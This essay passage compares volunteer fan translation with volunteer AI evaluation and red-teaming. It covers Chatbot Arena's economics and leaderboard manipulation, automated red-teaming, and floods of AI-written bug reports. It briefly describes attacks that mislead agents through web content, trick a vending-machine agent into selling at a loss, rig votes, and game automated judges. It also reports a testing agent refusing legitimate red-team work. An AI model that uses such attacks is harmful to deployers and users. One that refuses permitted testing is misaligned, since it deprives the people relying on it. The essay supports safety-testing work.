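Liang, who controlled the business, received the heaviest punishment, so in this case the gain and the risk fell partly on the same person. But in a letter published that December, which Liu translates, he apologised to all the group's members and wrote that his mistakes had made its programmers legally responsible too. Liu doesn't say what the programmers had known about the risk, or whether YYeTs paid them.

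Many fans were angrier with the state than with Liang. The news drew more than 500 million views on the social network Weibo, where users complained that they had no legal way to watch uncensored foreign programmes.

### Volunteers with a licence at Viki

Viki, a streaming site founded in 2007, built a legal business on volunteer subtitles. It licensed programmes, many of them Korean dramas, and let fans subtitle them on the site. It made money from advertising and subscriptions. The Japanese company Rakuten bought Viki in 2013 for a reported $200 million, which went to Viki's owners and not to the subtitlers.

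ViKi's defenders can point to its licences, which protect subtitlers from the kind of legal trouble that the people who ran YYeTs faced. Tessa Dwyer (2012), in *Fansub Dreaming on ViKi*, also points to its range of languages, many of which commercial subtitlers had neglected. If no company would pay for subtitles in a small language, a volunteer who makes them isn't taking a professional's job.

That defence is weaker for Spanish or French, because a streaming company would normally pay for those translations. Critics who share Terranova's view would add that Viki sold the work while the volunteers received mainly credit and thanks. Volunteers who contributed enough could also get free access to the paid service, but that access is worth little compared with the labour. If the requirement were 3,000 lines, a translator working at Ragbear's normal pace of 200 lines in two hours would need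 30 hours to earn a subscription that costs a few dollars a month.

By the narrower definition, Viki is still better than YYeTs because subtitlers could see the advertisements and the subscription offer before they started work. But early volunteers could not have foreseen the sale to Rakuten, and might have asked for more if they had.

### Chatbot Arena's voters

The largest business built on volunteer AI evaluation is Chatbot Arena, a public voting site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena.

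| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Students at Berkeley start the project |
| Spring 2025 | It becomes a company and raises $100 million |
| September 2025 | It begins selling evaluations based on users' feedback |
| January 2026 | It raises $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | Revenue reaches a rate of $100 million a year |
| October 2026 | It raises $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion |

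The two valuations come from Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice by the company's lawyers, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Accounts of Arena's business openly attribute its value to its users' unpaid work. Asplund explains in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that competitors pay contractors and people with doctorates to grade models, while Arena gets millions of people to do it for free and sells the results to AI laboratories. The investment firm Felicis writes that Arena users' judgments "fuel its insights and, increasingly, its revenue".

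In *$100M in eight months*, the chief executive, Angelopoulos, also thanks the voters for more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. Dividing $100 million by 82 million votes gives about $1.22 a vote. Voters cast those votes over about three years, so a year's revenue divided by a year's votes would be higher.

In return, visitors get free use of leading models, some of which they would otherwise have to pay for. According to Asplund, the chance to try unreleased models draws people in. Visitors cast about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, which suggests that many mainly want a free chatbot. Arena also has to pay for the site, so its revenue, like that of YYeTs, isn't all profit.

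This looks like a fair exchange for someone who arrived in 2026 and knew what the company did. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Arena's monthly visitors rose from five million in January to ten million in June, so news of its commercial success evidently didn't drive most people away. But many visitors probably never saw that news. People who voted in 2023 and 2024 were helping a university project, and nobody seems to have asked how they feel about having helped build a company worth billions.

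Visitors' questions can also be used in ways they didn't expect. In December 2026, Arena published a ranking of how often AI agents carry out dangerous requests. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) explains that the company picked 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request to each of 15 models five times, in an environment without internet access, and other models judged the results. On average, the models complied with about 15% of the attempts, and with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five tries. Across models, the rate for single attempts ranged from 3.6% to 44.2%.

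The ranking is useful to the public, but the people who wrote the requests became unpaid contributors to a safety test without intending to. Few people will sympathize with someone who asked a chatbot to help with fraud, but a company that reuses conversations like this should still say so on the page where people type, not only in its terms of use.

### Private tests and rigged votes

Arena's customers include the companies whose models it ranks, a conflict of interest similar to that of credit-rating agencies, which take money from the companies whose debt they rate. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's income depends on how much its customers use its services, so it has reason to encourage them to keep using them.

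The best-known criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), came before most of that revenue. It found that a few large companies could test several versions of a model privately on the site, then publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received about 30% combined. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but their argument about private testing doesn't depend on trusting Cohere.

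A calculation shows why choosing the best score matters. Arena's scores predict how often voters will prefer one model to another:

Chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

After about 1,200 votes, a model's score is typically about 10 points above or below its true value because of luck. If a company tests 27 equally good versions with that many votes each and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about 20 points too high.

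An extra 20 points can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. In the mid-November 2026 ranking in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the top model had 1,527 points, the second 1,520 and the seventh 1,503. Another 20 points would have put the seventh model in second place. The difference in quality would not have been noticeable, because a model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of the time.

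This is a worst case. Meta's versions weren't all equally good, so some of the advantage from picking the best would have been real. A released model also collects fresh votes, which gradually correct a lucky initial score. But if each of the 27 versions had received 1,200 votes, volunteers would have made over 32,000 judgments, mostly for product research that the public never saw. Some would have been happy to help, but others would have thought they were contributing to an open ranking.

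The operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that there was no point in publishing scores for models nobody else could use. They also disputed several of the figures, noting for example that the largest benefit the researchers attributed to having Arena data came from an automated test, not the voting site. The point about unreleased models is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a company shouldn't have to reveal how many versions it tried, which would let readers allow for luck.

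In April 2025, Meta embarrassed the ranking site LMArena by advertising a high ranking for a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. The site's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they tightened the rules. The released version later ranked far lower.

Testing before release continued. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site under the codename "summit", and describes such tests as an ordinary use of the leaderboard. Visitors who come for unreleased models presumably like this, but they would be better informed if Arena published the number of private versions behind each score.

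Outsiders could distort the rankings too. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena to show that about a thousand dishonest votes could change a model's position. The attack depended on voters recognising anonymous models, which the researchers could do more than 95% of the time. They worked on defences with people from Chatbot Arena, some of whom co-wrote the paper. The experiment did not show that anybody had rigged the real leaderboard.

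A thousand votes can reorder closely ranked models, even in a pool of 82 million, because each model's score depends only on the comparisons it appears in. Honest volunteers also lose when this happens, because a few people with a financial interest can cancel out their work.

Arena told investors and the public in October 2026 that the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe, and that it was taking on that role, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Its December safety ranking covered only open-weight models, which left out the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Arena called the ranking a preview and said it would test closed models by the same method next. How it reports those results will be a good test of its neutrality, because the makers of closed models are among the most likely customers for its evaluations.

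### Tolerance for fans and permission for testers

Fansubbers have mostly worked without legal protection, relying on copyright owners not to object and on rules they wrote themselves. Ragbear's subtitles, for instance, carry a notice that they are for learning and that commercial use is forbidden. Sfileydy's website had a similar warning and added that the group accepted no legal responsibility.

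Such notices may make a group look less threatening, but they don't bind the owner or the police. According to Liu, the authorities prosecuted Sfileydy during the 2009 campaign even though it refused commercial work. YYeTs told visitors that it offered no downloads of certain films for copyright reasons, and listed other websites where they could look. The studios still named it in 2014. Staying non-profit probably reduced the danger, since the case against Liang relied heavily on the site's income. But the authorities could stop tolerating a group at any time, and the newspaper article that praised YYeTs has since disappeared from the internet.

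Independent AI testers don't normally infringe copyright by asking a chatbot questions, but a company's terms of service may forbid the kinds of requests they need to make. The company can then suspend their accounts, and in some circumstances testers may worry about laws against computer misuse.

| | Fan translators | Independent AI testers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop them | Copyright owners and the state | Mainly the company that runs the system |
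| Most likely penalty | A demand to remove files, or closure of the site | Loss of the account |
| Worst penalty | Prison, as for Liang | A lawsuit or prosecution |
| Can they continue without the owner? | Yes, once they have a copy of the programme | Only if the model is open |
| Usual protection | Tolerance and non-profit codes | The company's written permission, if it gives any |

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections for testers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. A technical safe harbour protects these testers' accounts from suspension. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, companies could let an independent body, such as a university, vouch for testers, or offer banned users a fair appeal.

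Testers need a company to promise both that it won't sue them and that it won't suspend their accounts. With only one of these promises, they could still be sued or lose access halfway through a study. A company can't promise that a public prosecutor won't bring charges, although its written consent should make a prosecution for unauthorised access much harder. Somebody also still has to decide what counts as good faith, and companies have often kept that decision for themselves.

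*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for testers. It also calls for companies to run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and include safe harbours. A shared system would pass each report on to everyone it affects. This would be especially useful when the same flaw appears in several companies' models, since a volunteer who reports it to one company may not know about the others.

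Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. Cohere's terms allowed adversarial testing if testers reported their findings responsibly, but contained no explicit legal promise. In August 2024, Anthropic began offering selected researchers bounties for finding ways around its safeguards, and OpenAI ran a similar programme on biological risks in 2025.

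Bounty programmes give the chosen testers clear permission and often money, but they are much less help to a volunteer who notices a problem outside the permitted subject. For example, a nurse who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin shouldn't have to apply for a programme on biological weapons before checking whether it happens again. Organisers of public events can get the system's owner to agree in writing to their participants' tests, but the agreement would normally end with the event.

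Testers also have little control over what happens after they report a flaw. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that volunteers depend on companies' goodwill for access to the models and for any action on their findings. Companies have also rewarded outside experts with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars" (API credits pay for use of a company's models). An expert may accept those terms knowingly, unlike a volunteer who expects a report to lead to a repair and never learns that the company ignored it.

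### What the work does to testers

Red-teaming can also hurt the people who do it. Gillespie and colleagues compare it to content moderation, in which people review violent, sexual or hateful posts for social media companies to remove. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and several have sued the companies they worked for. Red-teamers see similar material, but they also have to help create it. A tester may spend an afternoon pretending to be a trafficker or a racist, and improving at the job involves thinking of more disturbing things to say.

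This can cause moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own values. Gillespie and colleagues also mention undercover police officers, who sometimes lose their sense of self after breaking rules for a good cause. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues add the examples of actors, therapists and conflict photographers, and suggest that red teams adopt the ways people in these professions protect themselves.

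The comparisons are a good reason to take the risk seriously, but an organiser can't use them to estimate how large it is, because a moderator may work full time for years and a volunteer may come for 50 minutes. Gillespie and colleagues didn't conduct a study for their essay, and they acknowledge that there is little research on red-teamers' mental health.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* reports measurements from 20 South Koreans who had attended regional universities outside Seoul. Many South Koreans look down on graduates of these universities, who can face worse treatment from employers and in dating. Of the 117 people who expressed interest in the study, seven showed signs of past trauma in a screening questionnaire. The researchers excluded these seven and gave them information about counselling.

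Each participant had 20 minutes of training and then 45 minutes to get an AI model to express prejudice against people like themselves. They made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. They filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

| Measure | Change after the task | Size of change (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
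| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | |

Cohen's *d* here is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person. If the changes followed a bell curve, a value of 1.08 would mean that distress rose for about 86% of people, or roughly 17 of the 20. The fall in esteem for their own group is less certain, because it only just met the usual standard of evidence (*p* = 0.049), and with six measures there is a fair chance that one would meet it by luck.

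Five participants had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One described a pounding heartbeat, and others felt hurt, drained or ashamed. Those who put in more effort also tended to lose more self-esteem, so the most conscientious testers may have been harmed most, although correlations among 20 people are unreliable.

Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and participants also reported feeling empowered by protecting their community from harmful AI. Someone can find a task upsetting and still want to do it, so enthusiasm gives organisers little evidence that a tester is coping.

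The study had no comparison group that did another demanding task for 45 minutes, so some of the strain may have come from hard work and frustration. It measured people immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether they felt better the next day. It may also understate the risk at an ordinary public event, because the researchers excluded the most vulnerable applicants and watched over the rest.

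### Protections that fan groups never needed

The researchers warned applicants about offensive content before they signed up, and promised the full $38 to anyone who stopped early. People trained in counselling psychology watched for distress during the task. Afterwards, participants had a break with an optional breathing exercise and a discussion of how they felt, and could contact a free counselling service for a week.

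No fan group in the studies of fansubbing and scanlation had anything like this, and few would have needed it. Fansubbers sometimes translate disturbing scenes, but they usually pick a programme because they like it, and they can turn down episodes they don't want to work on.

| Protection | Why fan groups could manage without it | Why AI exercises need it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and a right to refuse topics | Members know the programme and choose to work on it | Testers can't predict what a model will produce |
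| Time limits and breaks | The story sets the amount of disturbing material | Success can lead a tester to look for something worse |
| Support afterwards | Many members have friends in the group | Participants may go home alone after one session |
| Written permission from the owner | Fans can work from a copy | The owner of a closed model can cut off testers |
| Rules for storing and sharing results | A subtitle file is rarely dangerous | A successful attack may help a criminal |

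Gillespie and colleagues note that volunteers get only the protections that organisers are willing to provide. Offering a therapist isn't enough if people feel embarrassed about using one. When nobody used the on-call therapists at one public event, its organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe, but people may have needed help and not asked. It would be better to contact everyone a few days later, including those who left early.

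Supporting these testers takes staff. Five worrying reactions among 20 people is a rate of 25%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. An organiser running the same task with 500 similar people would therefore have to prepare for between about 45 and 245 of them to need further support. The number should be much lower for people looking for wrong sums or film spoilers, who could probably manage with a warning and a contact email address. An organiser who can't afford to support people through the more disturbing tests should leave them to an organisation that can.

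## When machines do the same work

An organiser who can't support people through disturbing tests may prefer to automate those tests. Automation can replace volunteers by doing their job faster or better, or assist them, for example by drafting a translation for a person to correct. It can also flood volunteer reviewers with more submissions than they can check.

### How streaming ended the race

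Fansubbers who competed on speed lost to companies with earlier access to episodes. In *Anime Fansubbing in the Age of Simulcasting*, Noh divides the older English-language anime groups into speed-subbers, who often sacrificed quality, and quality-subbers, who took their time. Official streaming services now often release an episode about an hour after its Japanese broadcast. They receive many episodes early and subtitle them in advance, so a group that has to wait for the broadcast can't keep up. Other fans, called rippers, use automated scripts to copy and share the official version, so even viewers who won't pay have little reason to wait for a fansub.

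Groups that focus on quality kept a smaller audience. The fansubbers Noh interviewed take pride in natural dialogue, on-screen signs re-lettered to match the picture, and song lyrics that viewers can sing along to. Some groups pick series in "Netflix jail", meaning that Netflix is holding them back in one country until it can release a whole season. But making fansubs brings little prestige now that most viewers have already seen the episode elsewhere. Many interviewees said they stayed for their friends. Noh spoke to people who were still active, so the interviews can't show what happened to those who stopped.

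### Automated red-teaming against people

Human testers could become redundant, as speed-subbers did, if software finds the same failures sooner. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. Training rewarded it for causing failures and rewarded the defending models for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios it had not trained on. Both tried to mislead GPT-5.1 through material that an AI agent reads as it works, such as a web page. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

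That is a very large gap, but its size may depend partly on how many attempts each side made, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't give. An attacker with a 13% chance on each attempt would succeed in 84% of scenarios if given 13 independent attempts at each. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper on attack success rates, warns against comparing rates without checking that they measure the same thing. In the Gray Swan contest of spring 2025, only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but people succeeded at least once in at least 97% of the pairings of a model with a target behaviour. The researchers kept 4,700 attacks, at most five for each pairing, so the attacks must have covered at least 940 of the 968 pairings.

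Extra attempts may explain some of GPT-Red's lead, but a developer still benefits from them, because software can keep trying all night. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red outside the laboratory, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order something worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

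People had chosen those three goals in advance. OpenAI also specified what counted as a successful attack in its training scenarios. GPT-Red is therefore strong evidence that software can beat people at reaching a known goal, but much weaker evidence that it would find a harm nobody had listed. GPT-Red can find new ways to reach a goal, though. An early version discovered a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. After OpenAI used such attacks in training, they worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

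Other automated testers also have gaps. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, the researcher Dheekonda reports that his agent's underlying model sometimes refused legitimate testing work because it classified the goal as harmful. Models with strong safeguards declined to write attacks involving sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Nobody had formally compared the agent with expert humans.

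Contests that pay for the number of breaks are the most exposed to automation. Half the prize money in the Gray Swan contest went to people who made the most breaks, and a similar contest today might mainly reward whoever had the best software. Beginners could also lose the easy failures they learn on.

### Machine translation among fans

Nobody seems to have counted how many fan translators use AI, but their communities often argue about it. One dispute involved Gaming Alexandria, a site that preserves material about old video games, including scans of Japanese magazines. Its head, Dustin Hubbard, used Google's Gemini model to build a tool that searches and translates the scans. Patreon donations had paid for part of the work, and Hubbard apologised a day after releasing the tool.

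Techdirt's *Greater Than Zero*, an opinion piece supporting Hubbard, quotes people on both sides. The game designer Max Nichols cancelled his donation and called the project "worthless and destructive". The journalist Felipe Pepe replied that human translation would be ideal but was impossible on this scale, since the magazine *Famitsu* alone has over 1,900 issues of a hundred or more pages each. At ten pages a day, one translator would need about 75 years to translate them all.

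Hubbard's supporters have the better case on searching. Someone looking for an old interview needs only a rough translation to find the right page, and the tool displays the original scan beside the English. Hubbard also advised scholars to consult a professional translator before quoting anything. His critics are more convincing about errors that readers don't notice. A commenter under the article pointed out that older translation software tends to produce awkward sentences, which make readers suspicious, while newer models can invent a fluent passage that a reader without Japanese would have no reason to check.

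Another commenter thought the reaction would have been milder if Hubbard had told donors about the plan first or raised money for it separately. People who gave money to preserve magazines hadn't agreed to pay for AI translations, so better software wouldn't resolve that complaint.

Black and Jacobs (2025), in *Fans and AI*, help explain why fans feel so strongly. Fan communities commonly expect people to ask permission, credit their sources and make no profit. In late 2024 an entrepreneur copied hundreds of fan stories and put AI-made audio versions on a commercial site, and many writers hid their stories from the public in response. Black and Jacobs also introduce an essay arguing that the labour of making something for other fans matters as well as the result. A fansubber who believes that may reject a machine's draft even if it saves three hours.

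In Popverse's *How AI translations of manga continues the 'enshitification' of the medium*, professional translators object that correcting a machine's draft often takes as long as translating from scratch and pays much less. One of them, Katrina Leonoudakis, gives the example of *neko kattemasu*, literally "cat have", a Japanese sentence that doesn't specify who has the cat or how many there are. A person can look at the drawing, but software that receives only the text has to guess. The translators have an obvious interest in the matter, but the German subtitles of one 2025 anime series included the words "ChatGPT said", which suggests that nobody had read them carefully. Another translator, Zack Davisson, thought AI might bring out series that could never earn enough to cover a human translation.

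AI testers can use machine translation with fewer objections if someone checks the output. For the Singapore challenge in January 2026, the organisers machine-translated their English exercises, and institutes in the participating countries reviewed the translations. IMDA also gave testers rules on how far they could use AI tools themselves.

### The end of curl's bounty

Flooding has done the most visible damage in open-source software. Curl, a free program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. A small team maintains it, some of them without pay, and for years the project paid outsiders who found security flaws. During 2025 it received a growing number of reports of flaws that AI had made up. Some described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened.

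Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several remedies. According to the technology news site LWN, he added a form that asked people whether they had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting that they had used it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped somewhat. The project announced in January 2026 that it would end the bounty on 1 February, and did so.

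Ending the payments didn't reduce the number of reports for long. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but the invented ones had almost disappeared. The project confirmed 15–16% of reports as security vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI, and many others described real but harmless bugs. The genuine reports brought a new difficulty, because an expert can dismiss an imaginary crash fairly quickly but may need hours or days to work out whether a real bug is dangerous. In a post quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026), Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had become worried about his hours.

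The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that within days the maintainers felt relieved and went back to the parts of the work they enjoyed. He could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited, though he doubted it. The break did not reduce the number of reports. According to his newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, about ten arrived each day during one weekend in October and for several days afterwards.

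From 26 October, the curl project asked people to post less serious flaws in public so that anyone could help assess them. Stenberg admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this doesn't reduce the work on each report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. An AI developer could copy the policy for arithmetic mistakes or film spoilers, but not for failures that would help someone hurt people.

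Other programmes ran into similar trouble:

- **Bugcrowd**, which runs bounties for other companies, received more than four times as many submissions during three weeks in March 2026, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false or of low quality.
- **HackerOne** paused submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, as Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports.
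- **Apple** introduced a limit in June on how many reports each researcher can have open at once, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*.
- **Google** stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty from 1 October. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid.

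Google's complaint may conflict less than it seems to with Stenberg's praise for the quality of recent reports. Most reports to curl aren't valid either, if "valid" means a confirmed vulnerability. Google also still paid for reports, which may have attracted more people who were guessing.

No organiser of an AI testing exercise appears to have described a similar flood of machine-written submissions. Durner, who took part in a contest that sent more than 600 submissions to volunteer jurors, wrote about it on his blog and mentions no such problem. Organisers may not have looked for it, or may not have wanted to publicise it. Many AI exercises have a protection that curl lacked, because participants test the model on the organiser's platform, which records the conversation. This prevents them from inventing failures, though they can still submit hundreds of real but trivial ones.

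### More submissions than anyone can read

An invented example shows why this matters even when software finds real failures. Suppose an AI testing project receives 100 submissions a week, of which 40% are valid. Its reviewers can read 200 a week, so they find all 40 valid ones. Then people start using AI to write submissions. The total rises to 1,000 a week, and the valid share falls to 8%.

There are now 80 valid submissions, twice as many as before, but reviewers who read a random 200 submissions will find only about 16 of the valid ones. The developer learns about fewer than half as many failures as before, even though the search has improved. To find 40 again by random reading, the reviewers would have to read 500 submissions a week.

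A limit on submissions per person helps only if people respond by choosing their best work. If the limit cut the total from 1,000 to 400 but left the valid share at 8%, the reviewers would still find 16 valid submissions. If it also raised the valid share to 20%, they would find 40 again. Curl now allows each contributor only two proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI, so that people finish each one properly before starting another.

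Organisers could also deduct points for invalid submissions. *SoK* (2026) analyses a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The rules scaled each system's score by the share of its submissions that were correct. For most systems, more than 80% of the reported flaws were valid. For one, only 61.8% were, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks. Unlike software, volunteers can be discouraged by a penalty.

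That would be a reason to have separate rules for people and software, but those rules depend on people being honest about which they used. Curl's form failed to get honest answers when money was at stake. The security contest organiser sylvie describes a better result at another event, where teams could declare that they used little AI and appear on a "humans only" scoreboard. The scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie, and the idea was popular.

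### Automated judges

The obvious remedy for machine-written submissions is to screen them automatically before people read them. In the table below, the reviewers in the example still read up to 200 submissions a week, but an automated judge picks which ones.

| What reviewers read | Submissions available to them | Valid ones found |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, before the flood | 100 | 40 |
| A random 200 from the flood | 1,000 | 16 |
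| Up to 200 passed by a weak judge (it passes 70% of valid submissions and 30% of others) | 332 | 34 |
| Everything passed by a good judge (it passes 90% of valid submissions and 10% of others) | 164 | 72 |

Even the weak judge more than doubles the number of valid submissions the reviewers find, so using one is worth trying. But a judge's mistakes may follow a pattern. Suppose 20 of the 80 valid submissions are in a language that the good judge misreads, and it rejects them all. The reviewers would still find 54 valid submissions, more than before the flood, so they probably wouldn't suspect a problem. If they used their remaining time to read 54 of the 854 rejected submissions, chosen at random, they would see only one or two of the 26 valid ones that the judge had missed, and could take weeks to notice the pattern. Sampling the rejected submissions separately in each language would reveal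 it sooner.

Recent measurements show how often software's findings are wrong. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers checked each one, and Stenberg (2026) gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports a smaller test of an automated red-teaming system in four set-ups, one with an enhanced version of the software and three with a simple version.

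| What the software reported | Findings | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curl: a security vulnerability | 45 | 5 | 11% |
| Curl: a real problem of any kind | 45 | 41 | 91% |
| Red-teaming: one long run, enhanced version | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Red-teaming: one long run, simple version | 0 | 0 | None to check |
| Red-teaming: three short runs, simple version, same starting point | 7 | 3 | 43% |
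| Red-teaming: three runs, simple version, different strategies | 16 | 2 | 13% |

The red-teaming samples are too small to show which method was best, but the curl results are more informative. The scanner usually reported real flaws in the code, but it was usually wrong to call them security risks. One report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

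Part of the disagreement was about standards. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, and Stenberg notes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that human reporters are also bad at judging severity. Even so, organisers should probably let software check whether a failure happens and leave people to decide whether it matters. Neither set of figures shows how many real problems the software missed, and misses are the more dangerous error in a safety test.

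Participants can also learn to pass the automated judge without following the rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that some submissions in the 2025 Gray Swan contest passed the automated judges without meeting the real criteria. In one, repeating a word was enough to pass a check on how much French the answer contained. Participants whose submissions failed could appeal to a stronger AI model and then to people at the UK's AI Security Institute. Appeals correct wrongful rejections, but they don't catch undeserved passes because participants have no reason to contest them.

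When most attempts fail, even a low rate of wrongly accepted failures can produce many false breaks. If the judges in that contest had wrongly accepted 1% of the failed attempts, about 17,500 of its 62,000 breaks would have been false. This strengthens the case for paying people to recheck a random sample of breaks.

### What is left for people

Software can test thousands of variations on a known failure, but someone must first decide what to worry about. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites studies finding that automation can broaden coverage but lacks the ethical reasoning and grasp of context needed to identify real-world harm. It proposes automating some tasks, giving people AI help with others and reserving the rest for people. Feffer and colleagues found that human instructions still influence what an automated search turns up.

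A volunteer may notice a harm because they weren't following a plan. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a funeral might find the answer accurate but cruel. If nobody had listed cruelty to the bereaved as a failure, an automated attacker would not have been directed to look for it, and a judge might have passed the answer. Once the volunteer reports it, software could try the question in a hundred forms and measure how often the problem occurs. Volunteers' advantage in noticing such harms may shrink as models improve, so organisers should keep testing it by giving people and software the same open-ended task.

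Local knowledge is harder to replace than the ability to write a language. An AI attacker can produce prompts in Khmer, but someone who knows Cambodia is more likely to recognise an insulting answer. Volunteers from each place could rate a few hundred answers, and the organiser could use their ratings to find where an automated judge makes mistakes.

People outside a company can also provide independent evidence of how well its models resist attacks. OpenAI built GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 to resist it, and then reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of one type of its attacks. That is impressive progress, but a model can learn to resist one attacker and remain weak against another. OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. The company plans to continue using human and third-party testers. NIST also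 values competitions between human red-teamers, because real attackers keep changing their methods and a fixed test soon goes out of date.

Some of the work that software leaves undone is unsuitable for volunteers. The subjects that Dheekonda's agent refused to test included self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, which are among the most distressing or dangerous to explore. Fansubbers could safely take over a series that a streaming service had neglected, but an organiser shouldn't give those subjects to unpaid strangers just because the agent refused to test them.
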